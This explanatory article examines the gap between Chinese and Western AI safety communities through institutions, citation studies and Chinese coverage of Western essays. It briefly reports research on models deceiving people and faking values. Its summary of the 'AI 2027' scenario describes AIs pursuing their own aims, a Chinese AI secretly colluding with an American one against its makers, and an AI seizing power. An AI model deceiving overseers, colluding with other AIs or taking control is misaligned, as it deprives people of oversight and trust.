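# The Information Gap Between Chinese and Western AI Safety Communities and Its Effect on International Cooperation

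## The two communities and the claim that one knows more than the other

AI safety is research and policy meant to keep artificial intelligence (AI) systems from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or loss of human control. China and the West, chiefly the United States and Britain, each have a community of specialists who work on it. Since 2017, people who work across China and the West have argued that the Chinese know far more about Western work than Westerners know about Chinese work. They first argued this about AI in general and later about safety. Some of them add that this difference, the information gap, hinders cooperation against dangers that cross borders.

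### Terms

Much of the discussion concerns frontier risk, which means severe harm from the most capable AI systems, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, or loss of human control. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that surveys the Chinese field, defines frontier AI as large general-purpose models and narrow systems in dangerous fields such as bioengineering. The definition excludes autonomous weapons and low-risk narrow systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo. The report also separates safety from security, the protection of AI systems against attack, although Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both.

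Writers on the gap often call it an information asymmetry. Economists use that term more strictly, for cases where one party holds facts that the other cannot get, as when the seller of a used car knows about its worn gearbox and the buyer does not. In everyday use, it means that one side has read less. Michael Chui, the host of McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, had the everyday sense in mind when he observed that very few Western practitioners keep up with Chinese-language material, even though Chinese authors publish much of it openly. Chui's co-host compared this to a one-way mirror, which is slightly inaccurate because a Western reader can overcome the barrier by learning Chinese, hiring a translator or using translation software.

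Some facts about Chinese AI are known only to insiders, an information asymmetry in the economist's sense that translation cannot fix. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly tests its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026, apparently Chinese ones, which found that developers published a safety report with only 3.6%. But this secrecy separates companies from outsiders more than it separates China from the West. A professor in Beijing presumably cannot read DeepSeek's unpublished tests either, and American companies also keep some of their models internal.

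### The Chinese institutions

China's frontier-risk community is small, and Lee judges that it has far less authority than the ministries responsible for security and industry. Concordia AI is the member foreigners are most likely to meet. Kwan Yee Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, describes it as a social enterprise focused on AI safety and governance. Its staff publish an English newsletter and reports that survey the whole field in China, and they brief companies and think tanks abroad. Concordia AI is therefore both a participant in the Chinese field and one of the main sources on it in English.

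Two government-backed laboratories do technical work, and both are profiled in *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, a 2024 report by the American think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy). According to the report, Shanghai AI Laboratory exists mainly to support the Chinese AI industry, yet its researchers built SALAD-Bench, a set of test questions on risks that include biological, chemical and cyber weapons. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence develops advanced models, but IAPS considered international cooperation its most significant contribution to safety. The academy has hosted safety sessions with foreign speakers at its annual conference and helps run the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists.

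CAICT, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is a think tank under the industry ministry that also tests models. Its evaluators check outputs for problems including gender bias, violent content and offences against "public order and morality". ChinAI, a newsletter of translations from Chinese, reported that CAICT invited Chinese companies in 2026 to register for a new round of assessments. TC260, a committee of the national standards body, wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework, a policy document now in its third version. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, calls TC260 China's "most influential AI standards body". Thorbecke, a Western columnist, writes that the September 2026 version of the framework adds the risk of losing control of AI. IAPS had already found that risk in a voluntary TC260 framework two years earlier, so either the new version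 gives it more prominence or Thorbecke missed the older one.

China has a body for dealing with foreign governments, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which launched in Paris in February 2025. Its founders present it as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it is a coalition rather than a new agency. Its members include CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy, and its listed address and telephone number are at Tsinghua University. At least in mid-2025, its main job was to represent China abroad, and it did not test models itself. The people behind it are well connected at home and overseas, and include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest prize; Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet; and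 Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

The main companies are Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. Lee argues that they worry less about catastrophic risks than about breaking rules on politically sensitive content, which can put them out of business. Their practices changed in late 2026. Tencent issued an 81-page system card (a developer's account of a model's abilities, risks and tests) for its Hy4 model. The card included independent evaluations of frontier risks, which Thorbecke says was a first for a major Chinese AI company. Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of its latest model before release. Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported a new safety department at ByteDance in October.

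### The Western institutions

In the West, the companies that build the most capable models, above all OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also employ many of the safety researchers. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic have published much-discussed evidence of models deceiving people or pretending to share human values. Governments came later, with Britain and the United States announcing the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023 at an international summit at Bletchley Park in England. Staff at both institutes test models for abilities that would help someone mount a biological or cyber attack, and both have researched how developers could argue rigorously that a system is safe. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the American one is called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

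Nonprofits work alongside the companies and governments. The Center for AI Safety in San Francisco organised a one-sentence statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and leading Chinese academics signed it. Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Western researchers also publish a good deal on public discussion sites, mainly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where an argument can circulate for months before it becomes a paper, or may never become one.

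A few Western groups specialise in China. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment and IAPS read Chinese documents for a living, so Western specialists vary widely in how much they know about China. The two communities also overlap at senior levels. Contributors to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment of advanced AI, include Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI and people from Apollo Research, Carnegie and British and American universities.

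### How the claim arose

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made an early version of the argument in February 2017, in an interview for *The Atlantic*'s article *China’s Artificial-Intelligence Boom*. He said China had a "fairly deep awareness" of the English-speaking world, "but the opposite is not true." He had noticed that Chinese write-ups of talks at a Barcelona conference circulated at once, but he never found any in English. He also pointed out that Google and Microsoft got far more publicity than Baidu for similar advances in machine translation and speech recognition.

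This evidence is weak. The complaint about publicity concerned his own employer, and press coverage is a poor guide to what researchers know. English speakers may also have had less need for write-ups of an international conference, where English is the usual language. He also said that the cleverest new ideas about neural network design still came from the United States, which suggests a different explanation for the imbalance. If he was right, researchers had good reason to read American work, whatever their language.

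Jeffrey Ding, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, gave the claim its best-known form in April 2019, when he described a "language asymmetry" between the Chinese-speaking and English-speaking communities. His article drew on ChinAI, a newsletter of translations he had begun after finding a 500-page book on China's AI strategy, by CAICT and the technology company Tencent, that few Western analysts had digested. Ding wrote that Chinese outlets translated and analysed big Western developments "within a day or two" because China's technology media were growing fast and highly competitive. *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (The China Project, 2019) quotes his fuller explanation for *MIT Technology Review*, that most Chinese researchers can read English and Chinese versions of nearly all major Western research appear immediately, "but the reverse is not true".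 Also in April 2019, TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, called the problem Ding was trying to solve an "information asymmetry" and credited Andrew Ng with making the point years earlier.

By then Ding had published 48 issues, so he knew what was missing in English, but he was drawing on experience and did not measure what either side read. Safety was not his main concern, though he mentioned two Chinese thinkers on the subject, the philosopher Zhao Tingyang and the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua, who argued that researchers should stay away from human-level AI even if it is possible. He put more stress on how the gap led Westerners to overrate Chinese capabilities. English-language headlines described China's technology giants as outspending Silicon Valley, while an essay in Chinese by the investment writer Li Guofei, based on interviews inside Tencent, described customer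 data scattered among rival departments and "pitifully few" engineers dedicated to improving algorithms.

Concordia AI applied the idea to safety in its first landscape report, in October 2023. The summary states that international understanding of China's thoughts and actions on AI safety "remains limited", and the report aimed to close that "knowledge gap". Brian Tse, Concordia's chief executive, shared it with other participants at the Bletchley Park summit days later. This claim is narrower than Ding's because it leaves out how much Chinese specialists know about the West. It also comes from an organisation whose work is to supply the missing knowledge.

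Researchers with no such role have run into the same shortage. In 2024, IAPS had to review open sources systematically to identify Chinese bodies that the British and American institutes might talk to, partly because China had not yet named a counterpart. Four months after CnAISDA's launch, Singer and colleagues still wrote that "little has been publicly reported" about it. In October 2026, a Concordia AI delegation briefed staff at OpenAI and met other American technology companies. According to a Politico story cited in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell 2026), American researchers particularly wanted answers to two basic questions: whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Published documents partly answer the second question, but they cannot settle the first,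 which concerns a government's intentions.

### Three claims in one

People who invoke the gap usually assert three things together:

1. Chinese AI safety specialists follow Western work.
2. Western AI safety specialists do not follow Chinese work.
3. The difference makes international cooperation on AI safety harder.

Any of these could be true without the others, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

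*Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) examines more than 60 Chinese media pieces about four Western essays on advanced AI. These pieces are good evidence of an interested public, but showing that Chinese specialists follow Western work requires evidence about the specialists themselves. The media pieces are weaker evidence about the people who design safety tests or draft standards, who may read the original essays or may read neither the essays nor the coverage.

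Western neglect of Chinese work probably varies with the kind of work. Chinese scientists publish many of their technical papers in English, including SALAD-Bench, so if Western researchers overlook these, language cannot be the reason. Language is a much more plausible explanation for neglect of standards, policy papers and expert commentary, which mostly appear in Chinese. The degree of neglect also depends on which Western readers are counted, since an analyst at Carnegie and an engineer at OpenAI differ greatly in how much Chinese they read.

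The claim that the gap harms cooperation is the hardest to establish. On the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Kwan Yee Ng recalled that after ChatGPT launched, some influential voices argued that China did not care about AI risks or was unlikely to act on them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the talk of a race may rest on misconceptions about China's priorities and appears to be undermining international cooperation. But the gap is the cause only if better-informed people would choose differently, and they might not. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on advanced AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything down. Lee explains the two countries' positions by what each wants from AI, and those aims could still differ even if the two governments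 understood each other perfectly.

It also matters who is ignorant. Talks between governments involve a few dozen people, and some of them, like Xue Lan and Fu Ying, have spent years in international meetings. If a few well-read negotiators are enough to make an agreement work, it may make little difference that thousands of Western engineers have never read a Chinese standard. But if the agreement needs support from legislators, companies and the researchers who advise them, their ignorance could cause it to fail.

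## What citations and publication counts show about the gap

Citations are a public record of whose research authors know, or at least choose to credit. Economists and computer scientists have used them to compare China with the United States. Their studies cover AI research, patents, chemistry or science as a whole rather than AI safety, but they still bear on two of the three claims: that Chinese specialists follow Western work, and that Western specialists do not follow Chinese work. In all of these studies, "Chinese" and "American" describe where authors work, whatever their nationality.

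### Citations at a leading AI conference

*One Venue, Two Conferences* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2022) examines papers from 2012 to 2021 at NeurIPS, an AI conference where authors from every country publish in English. The team started with all 9,460 papers and dropped those whose authors they could not trace, those from multinational companies such as Google and Tencent, and those with authors from more than one region. Of the remaining 1,792 papers, 60% were American, 34% Chinese and the rest European.

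Chinese papers made up 9% of the citations in American papers, while American papers made up 34% of the citations in Chinese ones. There were more American papers to cite, so a fair comparison requires dividing each figure by the cited country's share of the sample.

| Citing papers | Cited papers | Share of citations | Share of sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | American | 41% | 60% | 0.68 |
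| American | Chinese | 9% | 34% | 0.26 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 21% | 34% | 0.62 |
| Chinese | American | 34% | 60% | 0.57 |

The four ratios are useful only in comparison with each other. All are below 1, even for countries citing themselves, presumably because many citations went to other countries or to papers that the team could not place. A ratio of 0.26 therefore does not mean that American authors missed three-quarters of the Chinese work they should have cited. American authors cited American papers about 2.6 times as readily as Chinese ones (0.68 against 0.26), while Chinese authors cited Chinese papers only about 1.1 times as readily as American ones (0.62 against 0.57). On these figures, nearly all the separation comes from American authors' preference for American papers, which is consistent with the claim about Western neglect.

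But this calculation assumes that the papers available to cite had the same national mix as the sample, which is doubtful. NeurIPS papers cite work from anywhere, much of it from earlier years when China published less. The sample also probably contains too many Chinese papers, because Zhao and colleagues took authors' institutions from AMiner, a Chinese company whose records seem to cover Chinese authors better.

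The sample has 1.8 American papers for each Chinese one. If the ratio in the available literature were 2.7, both groups would favour their own work equally, by a factor of 1.7. If it were 4.6, American authors would show no preference for American work, and Chinese authors would favour Chinese work by a factor of 2.8. The study is good evidence that the two groups draw on different literatures, but it doesn't show which group is responsible, though Zhao and colleagues conclude that each side under-cites the other.

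Some of the separation reflects different interests. Tracking many people at once in video is an active field in China, for example, while North American researchers have avoided it because they worry about the misuse of biometric data. But some abstract methods have also stayed local. Zhou Zhihua, the computer scientist who argued against pursuing human-level AI, proposed "deep forests" with a colleague in 2017 as an alternative to neural networks. By 2022 their paper had more than 600 citations, most of them Chinese.

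The study also describes a case suggesting that Chinese researchers do not absorb everything Western researchers discuss. Duke University withdrew a set of video recordings because its researchers had not obtained consent from the students in them, but researchers in China kept using the recordings. They may not have heard of the objection, or they may have heard it and disagreed, and citations don't show which.

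### Whether quality explains the difference

In *Who stands on the shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?*, Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025) tested whether American authors cite Chinese work less because less of it is good. They studied chemistry, a field in which China is especially strong. Across about 659,000 papers from 2000 to 2018, Chinese papers received 48% fewer American citations than papers from other foreign countries. Controlling for publication year and journal halved the difference to 24%.

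For their stricter main test, they picked 751 of the most productive chemists outside the United States, 156 of them in China. They matched the Chinese chemists' papers with papers from other countries that appeared in the same journal and year and had about as many citations from outside the United States. They gave less weight to Chinese citations of Chinese papers because Chinese authors cite each other so much. They then used software to find American papers on closely related subjects that might have cited the matched papers. These American papers were 28% less likely to cite a Chinese paper than a comparable one from elsewhere.

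Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2023), an earlier working paper with the same title, tested several explanations for the shortfall in citations. Language did not seem to explain it, since all the papers were in English and chemists in English-speaking countries had no advantage. Prejudice against Chinese names is also an unlikely cause, because chemists with Chinese names who worked outside China received as many American citations as anyone else. Personal connections mattered more. The shortfall was about half as large for Chinese chemists who had trained in the United States, and it largely disappeared when the American paper had an author with a Chinese surname. This suggests that Chinese research reaches American chemists partly through people who have studied or worked in both countries.

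This is better evidence of American neglect than the NeurIPS figures, because it compares papers of similar standing on similar subjects. It also suggests that the neglect is moderate, since American chemists who cite Chinese papers 28% less often than comparable foreign ones still cite many of them. The pattern may differ in AI, where researchers post papers online immediately and the field moves faster, but elite chemists are probably not unusually parochial.

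### How much Chinese authors rely on Chinese and American work

Chinese authors also cite each other a great deal. *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025) measured home bias, the tendency of researchers to cite work from their own country more than its share of the literature would predict. It used citations to 3.75 million articles in 461 leading English-language journals from 2000 to 2021. China produced about 15% of the world's papers, so without any bias about 15% of the citations to Chinese articles would have come from China. Instead, 57% did, a home bias of 42 percentage points. The United States produced 21% of papers and 37% of the citations to American articles, a bias of 16 points. China had the largest home bias of any country, both overall and in 18 of 20 fields.

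China's measured home bias rises both when Chinese authors cite each other more and when foreigners cite them less, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean that Chinese scientists ignore foreign work. In the 2023 working paper, Qiu and colleagues attribute the bias partly to missing citations from foreign authors. They suggest that academics in China have reasons to cite colleagues who influence grants and promotions. Some may therefore cite senior colleagues as a courtesy while still reading American papers. Qiu and colleagues also found that, in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely to link papers on the same topic.

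The reference lists of Chinese papers show more directly what their authors use. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) examined 2.1 million science and engineering papers by Chinese teams and 2.8 million by American and British teams, all published from 2011 to 2019. Its estimates imply that about 21% of the references in Chinese papers went to American work, compared with 1.7% of the references in American and British papers that went to Chinese work. For references to papers from the previous five years, the shares were about 14% and 2.6%. This difference is smaller because there was little Chinese research to cite in earlier decades.

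Dividing these figures for recent work by the two countries' shares of world publications in the home-bias study, 21% and 15%, gives ratios of about 0.66 for Chinese citing of American work and 0.18 for American and British citing of Chinese work. The comparison is rough because the two studies use different databases and years, and it doesn't account for quality. But the result resembles the NeurIPS one and depends much less on old papers, so it strengthens the case that the imbalance is real.

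The imbalance has narrowed a little, but only because Chinese scientists now use less American work. Flynn and colleagues found that after 2016, as relations between the two countries worsened, the share of references in Chinese papers that went to American work fell by 6.5%, and by 10% for recent work. They measured these falls against citations of British work in the same papers, so a general shift towards Chinese sources cannot explain them. On average, American scientists' citations of Chinese work did not change. The study concludes that Chinese scientists were losing touch with recent American research, not just changing whom they credited.

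The personal connections that matter in chemistry also weakened. After 2016, students of Chinese ethnicity became 15% less likely to enter American doctoral programmes, and those who graduated in the United States became 4% less likely to stay for their first job. Flynn and colleagues also report that scientists of Chinese ethnicity in the United States began citing less research from China. If other American researchers learn about Chinese research largely through these scientists, Western knowledge of it could decline even as the research improves.

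Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026) compared patent citations within AI itself in *AI Patents in the United States and China*. They identified about 877,000 American AI patents up to 2023 and 652,000 Chinese ones from 2010 onwards. They calculated how often Chinese patents cite the average available American patent, and divided this by how often they cite the average available Chinese patent. They did the same for citations made by American patents. A ratio of 1 would mean no preference for either country. Because they counted the patents that existed in each year, they avoided the main weakness of the NeurIPS ratios.

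They found that Chinese AI inventors rely on American patents more than American AI inventors rely on Chinese ones. The imbalance is larger in AI than in other technology, because Chinese AI patents draw on American patents more heavily than other Chinese patents do, and American AI patents draw on Chinese patents less heavily than other American patents do. It is greatest in fields based on algorithms and data, and smaller in hardware. Citations in both directions have generally risen since 2005, so the decline that Flynn and colleagues found in science as a whole may not extend to AI. However, patents are weaker evidence of what people read than papers are, because patent examiners add some of the citations.

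Chinese researchers have also followed American topics. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (Min, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the keywords of all-Chinese and all-American AI papers from 2000 to 2019. Chinese research used to take up topics later than American research, but the delay had disappeared by 2018. The earlier delay is consistent with Chinese researchers watching American work closely. Its disappearance is harder to interpret, because they may have begun to follow American work faster or to choose the same topics independently.

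### How much Chinese safety research there is

China produces enough AI safety research that Western specialists would miss a substantial amount by neglecting it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counted English-language articles on AI safety from 2019 to 2024 and found 11,829 with at least one American author and 6,772 with at least one Chinese author. Germany came third with 2,588 and Britain fourth with 2,471. Annual output grew by 365% in China over the period and by 66% in the United States, so a Western researcher's impression of the Chinese field from 2019 is now outdated. Tsinghua University produced 588 articles, second in the world to Carnegie Mellon's 646.

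Chinese articles averaged 35.5 citations and American ones 48.1, but the two were about equally likely to be among the most cited. ETO's top-cited group contains 1,643 American and 916 Chinese articles, about 14% of each country's total. Given China's home bias, citations from within China may account for some of this success. Even so, it is hard to argue that the Chinese literature is too unimportant for Western specialists to read.

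These counts are much too broad to measure research on frontier risk. *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO trained a machine-learning model to pick out articles on a wide range of safety and security concerns, and that the model sometimes includes articles by mistake. The ten companies with the most articles include IBM and the car-parts maker Bosch but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. A list of the leading companies in frontier-risk research would look very different. OpenAI and Anthropic are probably missing partly because they publish much of their safety research on their own websites.

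A count this broad could hide a large difference between the countries. China might produce more than half as many safety articles as the United States while producing far fewer on loss of control or dangerous capabilities, or the reverse. Concordia AI's counts of Chinese frontier-safety papers are a better guide to that smaller field. ETO estimates that safety research of every kind made up only about 2% of AI articles between 2018 and 2023. AI researchers in either country may therefore read the other's papers every day and still know little about its safety research.

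### Joint papers

The two countries look less separate in co-authorship, through which researchers learn about each other's work directly. American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). In safety research, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the country whose researchers most often co-author papers with Americans, and it has kept that position. Safety is again a broad category, but these figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the two communities barely know each other.

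Part of the explanation is that the United States and China have the most AI researchers, so they would produce many joint papers even if each researcher were quite unlikely to work with someone from the other country. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author. Min and colleagues found that more than 70% of AI papers with a Chinese author had only Chinese authors, and fewer than 12% had an American co-author. Zhao and colleagues add that American institutions work with Western European ones more than with Chinese ones, which is compatible with China being the largest single partner country. The links may also be weakening. The science journalist Gemma Conroy (2024) reported that China's research collaborations with other countries had declined since 2020, most sharply with the United States.

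The two communities are probably less separate than the NeurIPS figures suggest. The study left out every paper with authors from more than one region, and those authors are probably the most likely to know both literatures. It also left out multinational companies, and therefore their laboratories, such as Microsoft Research Asia. Bucknall and colleagues note that a team there introduced deep residual networks in 2015, a major advance in training large neural networks.

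However, joint work may do little to spread other Chinese research. In the chemistry study, Chinese papers with American co-authors did not attract noticeably more American citations than other Chinese papers. The American co-author learns about the Chinese team's work, but uninvolved colleagues may not.

### Research that citations do not capture

Citations don't reliably show what people have read, because people can read a paper without citing it or cite it after reading only the abstract. Safety specialists are especially likely to read without citing, since an engineer who tests models at a company or an official who drafts standards may follow research closely and publish nothing. Much Western discussion also takes place on sites such as LessWrong, so a Chinese researcher could know it well without these studies detecting it. A survey could test the claim about knowledge directly by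 asking safety specialists in both countries to name the other country's main institutions, rules and recent findings.

The databases also cover mainly research in English. Qiu and colleagues note that Chinese journals outside these databases get almost all their citations from researchers in China, so they probably underestimate American neglect of Chinese research. The databases omit Chinese-language standards, government plans and expert commentary, which Western policymakers may need more than technical papers. They could miss more research in future because, according to Flynn and colleagues, the Chinese government changed academic incentives in March 2020 and no longer encourages publishing in international journals.

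## How Western safety work reaches Chinese readers, and what is left out

Western arguments about advanced AI often appear first as essays or long online reports, which citation databases miss. Duff studied how Chinese media covered four of them, and *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines the first days of one report's coverage in more detail. These texts reach many Chinese readers quickly, but the coverage leaves out much of their discussion of China.

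### From the English original to a Chinese audience

Most Chinese specialists can read the originals in English, and all four essays seem to be freely accessible in mainland China. Some of the wider public may read them too. "AI 2027", a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years, came out in April 2025. Within days, a discussion of it on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, had about 155,000 views, while the only full Chinese translation the analysts found had 105 views. They concluded that Zhihu users were reading the English report, though some may have read only a Chinese summary.

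Such summaries come mainly from technology media. Two of the leading outlets, AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心), publish on the messaging app WeChat and have millions of followers each. In 2019 Ding, who was already translating articles from both, remarked on the speed of Chinese coverage, and they are still as fast. AI Era published an article on "AI 2027" less than a day after its release. In January 2026 it took a day to summarise "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the risks of AI by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

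Larger sites then republish these articles. AI Era's piece on "AI 2027" went from WeChat to Sina Finance and then to The Paper, a state media outlet. Lesser-known writers seem to copy from it as well. Several said the report was 76 pages long, as AI Era's headline did, but it has 71. The mistakes and omissions in one hurried summary can therefore spread widely.

Think tanks also pass on foreign work, including more official documents. *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026) introduced the report, a scientific assessment, to Chinese readers in the month of its release. Liu and Yuan, both research assistants at a Fudan University centre, originally published the article on WeChat. Researchers at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance have written reports on what China can learn from foreign rules on algorithms, according to *China's AI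 Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023).

### How much coverage the essays received

Duff analysed 61 Chinese sources, mostly articles and forum discussions. All four essays predict superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a few years.

| Essay | Main argument | Chinese sources | Estimated readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness" | The United States should keep its lead through an AI version of the Manhattan Project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
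| "Superintelligence Strategy" | States may deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027" | The United States and China race towards superintelligence | More than 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology" | Powerful AI brings severe risks, but there are ways to defend against them | More than 20 | Over 1 million |

Most of the sources had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. Zhihu threads had the most views, with nearly 280,000 for those on Amodei's essay and nearly 200,000 for those on "AI 2027". View counts measure readership only roughly, because one person can view a page several times and many leave after a few lines. Some coverage also had causes other than interest in the subject. "Situational Awareness" received a second wave of coverage about a year after publication because its author, Leopold Aschenbrenner,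 was earning high returns with his hedge fund.

Duff classed 85% of the sources as neutral, meaning they took no position on the essay's content, and he describes the coverage as serious and sympathetic. Neutral coverage need not be sympathetic, since a journalist can summarise a forecast without believing it. AI Era ended its "AI 2027" article with critics who called the forecast unscientific and unrealistic. Some Zhihu users dismissed it as "semi-science fiction", while another took it more seriously because its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had made accurate predictions before. The coverage does show that Chinese readers can easily find the main Western arguments about losing control of AI, usually without hostile commentary.

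### What the summaries leave out

Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four essays, and most of those did so only in passing. The share that mentioned it was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for "The Adolescence of Technology". This implies a share of about half for the other two essays, which are largely about rivalry between states.

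AI Era's timeline of "AI 2027", for example, omits China entirely. In the original scenario, China recognizes the importance of advanced AI in mid-2026, and its government gathers the country's research around a fictional company called DeepCent. Chinese spies steal a leading American model, and a Chinese AI later betrays its makers by negotiating secretly with an American one. The AI Era version goes straight from automated programming in early 2026 to job losses later that year. It then covers an algorithmic breakthrough in March 2027 and ends in December, when an AI called Agent-5 is consolidating its power and humans have a few months left to control their future.

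This cut weakens the scenario's safety argument as well as its political content. In the scenario, competition pushes both countries to cut corners despite signs that their AI systems have aims of their own. Readers of the edited timeline learn that people lose control of AI but not why they fail to stop, which is the part most relevant to cooperation between the two countries.

*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* attributes such omissions mainly to self-censorship by writers who fear losing their accounts or worse. They have reason to be careful, as the Carnegie Endowment describes a WeChat user's joke about Xi Jinping's remarks on immortality that never reached the colleague it was sent to. Duff also thinks that writers and editors made most of the cuts themselves, without state instruction, because the originals remain accessible and some Chinese sources openly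 discuss the passages about China. But he suggests they also made cuts because readers of technology news are more interested in technology than in geopolitics.

Either reason could explain AI Era's timeline, since any short summary must omit things. Other cases point more clearly to self-censorship. Wall Street News (华尔街见闻), a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's essay but dropped the paragraph that singles out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A Chinese headhunting firm's translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities", and a lack of interest in politics is an unlikely reason to disguise a name. Similarly, a blogger who covered the sensitive parts of "AI 2027" referred to China as "East Big" (东大).

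The gap between 60% and 18% is also consistent with self-censorship, because Amodei criticises the party directly, while "AI 2027" includes China as part of a story. But that story is about a race involving China, so it is also harder to retell without mentioning China. Neither study could include articles that platforms had already deleted, so the original coverage may have mentioned China more often than these figures suggest.

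Some cuts removed safety material. A Chinese uploader subtitled the first 46 minutes of a three-hour interview with two of the "AI 2027" authors. The excerpt ends before the sections on the race with China and on misalignment, in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. It also leaves out a section on whether superintelligence could transform science, so the uploader may simply have stopped early.

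### Why following Western work is not the same as knowing it well

Chinese readers who follow this coverage closely can still misjudge the people it describes. AI Era described Amodei as "gentle and elegant", but someone who relied on such summaries might not learn that he is a prominent advocate of restricting chip exports to China, or that his essay says the Chinese Communist Party has a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare".

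State media stress what the technology media leave out. After Amodei called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, an editorial in the state-backed *Global Times* described his essay as a "Cold War playbook" (The Straits Times, *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*, 2026). Two days later, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a *Global Times* article, quoted three Chinese experts who were also suspicious of the call. Ma Jihua, a telecoms specialist, said that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, called the warnings about runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments had not given them an overwhelming lead. Zhou Mi, another trade researcher, blamed an American habit of zero-sum thinking.

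None of the three is an AI safety specialist, and a state newspaper chose their quotations for an English-language article, so the quotations are weak evidence of what Chinese specialists believe. But the suspicion also appears outside state media. Zhihu users complained that "AI 2027" was biased against China, and some suspected that its authors wanted to influence American policy.

Senior figures in Chinese AI expressed a milder version of this view at a forum in Hong Kong in late 2026, according to Kanchwala's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which draws on a *South China Morning Post* report. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount",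 but also favoured restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals. Xue Lan, who moderated the session, warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it.

These men evidently understood the Western argument and objected to the proposed remedy, so a lack of information cannot explain their doubts. Suspicion is also partly reasonable, because Amodei's September essay called for tighter chip controls on China. A Chinese specialist who read the full essay might be more suspicious than one who read a summary that left out the passages on China.

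The secrecy of American companies makes the suspicion hard to dispel. Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. If this is true, it answers Ma's charge, but outsiders can't check it. Chinese specialists are also presumably less likely than Western ones to know someone who works there.

Translation adds a smaller problem, because people in China use the word *anquan* for everything from extreme risks to the control of politically sensitive content, as the Carnegie Endowment points out. A Chinese official who hears of a Western proposal on AI *anquan* may think it concerns quite different dangers than it does.

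### How foreign ideas enter Chinese regulation

Foreign ideas have reached Chinese regulators before. Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. An event or a new technology creates a problem, and the views of Xi and the party determine how officials understand it. Scholars, journalists, think tanks and company lobbyists then debate solutions in the "world of ideas", and ministries turn some of their proposals into rules. In practice, proposals move back and forth between the layers.

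Foreign work enters mainly through the third layer. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator that drafted the first major AI rules, has limited technical and legal expertise. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) found that the agency's officials may consult more than 100 experts on a single regulation and ask some of them to draft parts of it.

He traced this process for deepfakes, realistic fake images or recordings made with AI. The first article about them in Chinese state media, in August 2018, reported on an American military research project to detect fake videos. Nearly all the early articles cited American research. In 2019 a face-swapping video went viral in China, and legislators soon banned such uses of a person's likeness. The next year Tencent's research institute published a report that discussed American and European legislative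 proposals and recommended the more neutral term "deep synthesis". Regulators adopted both the term and the institute's broad definition in their 2022 rules.

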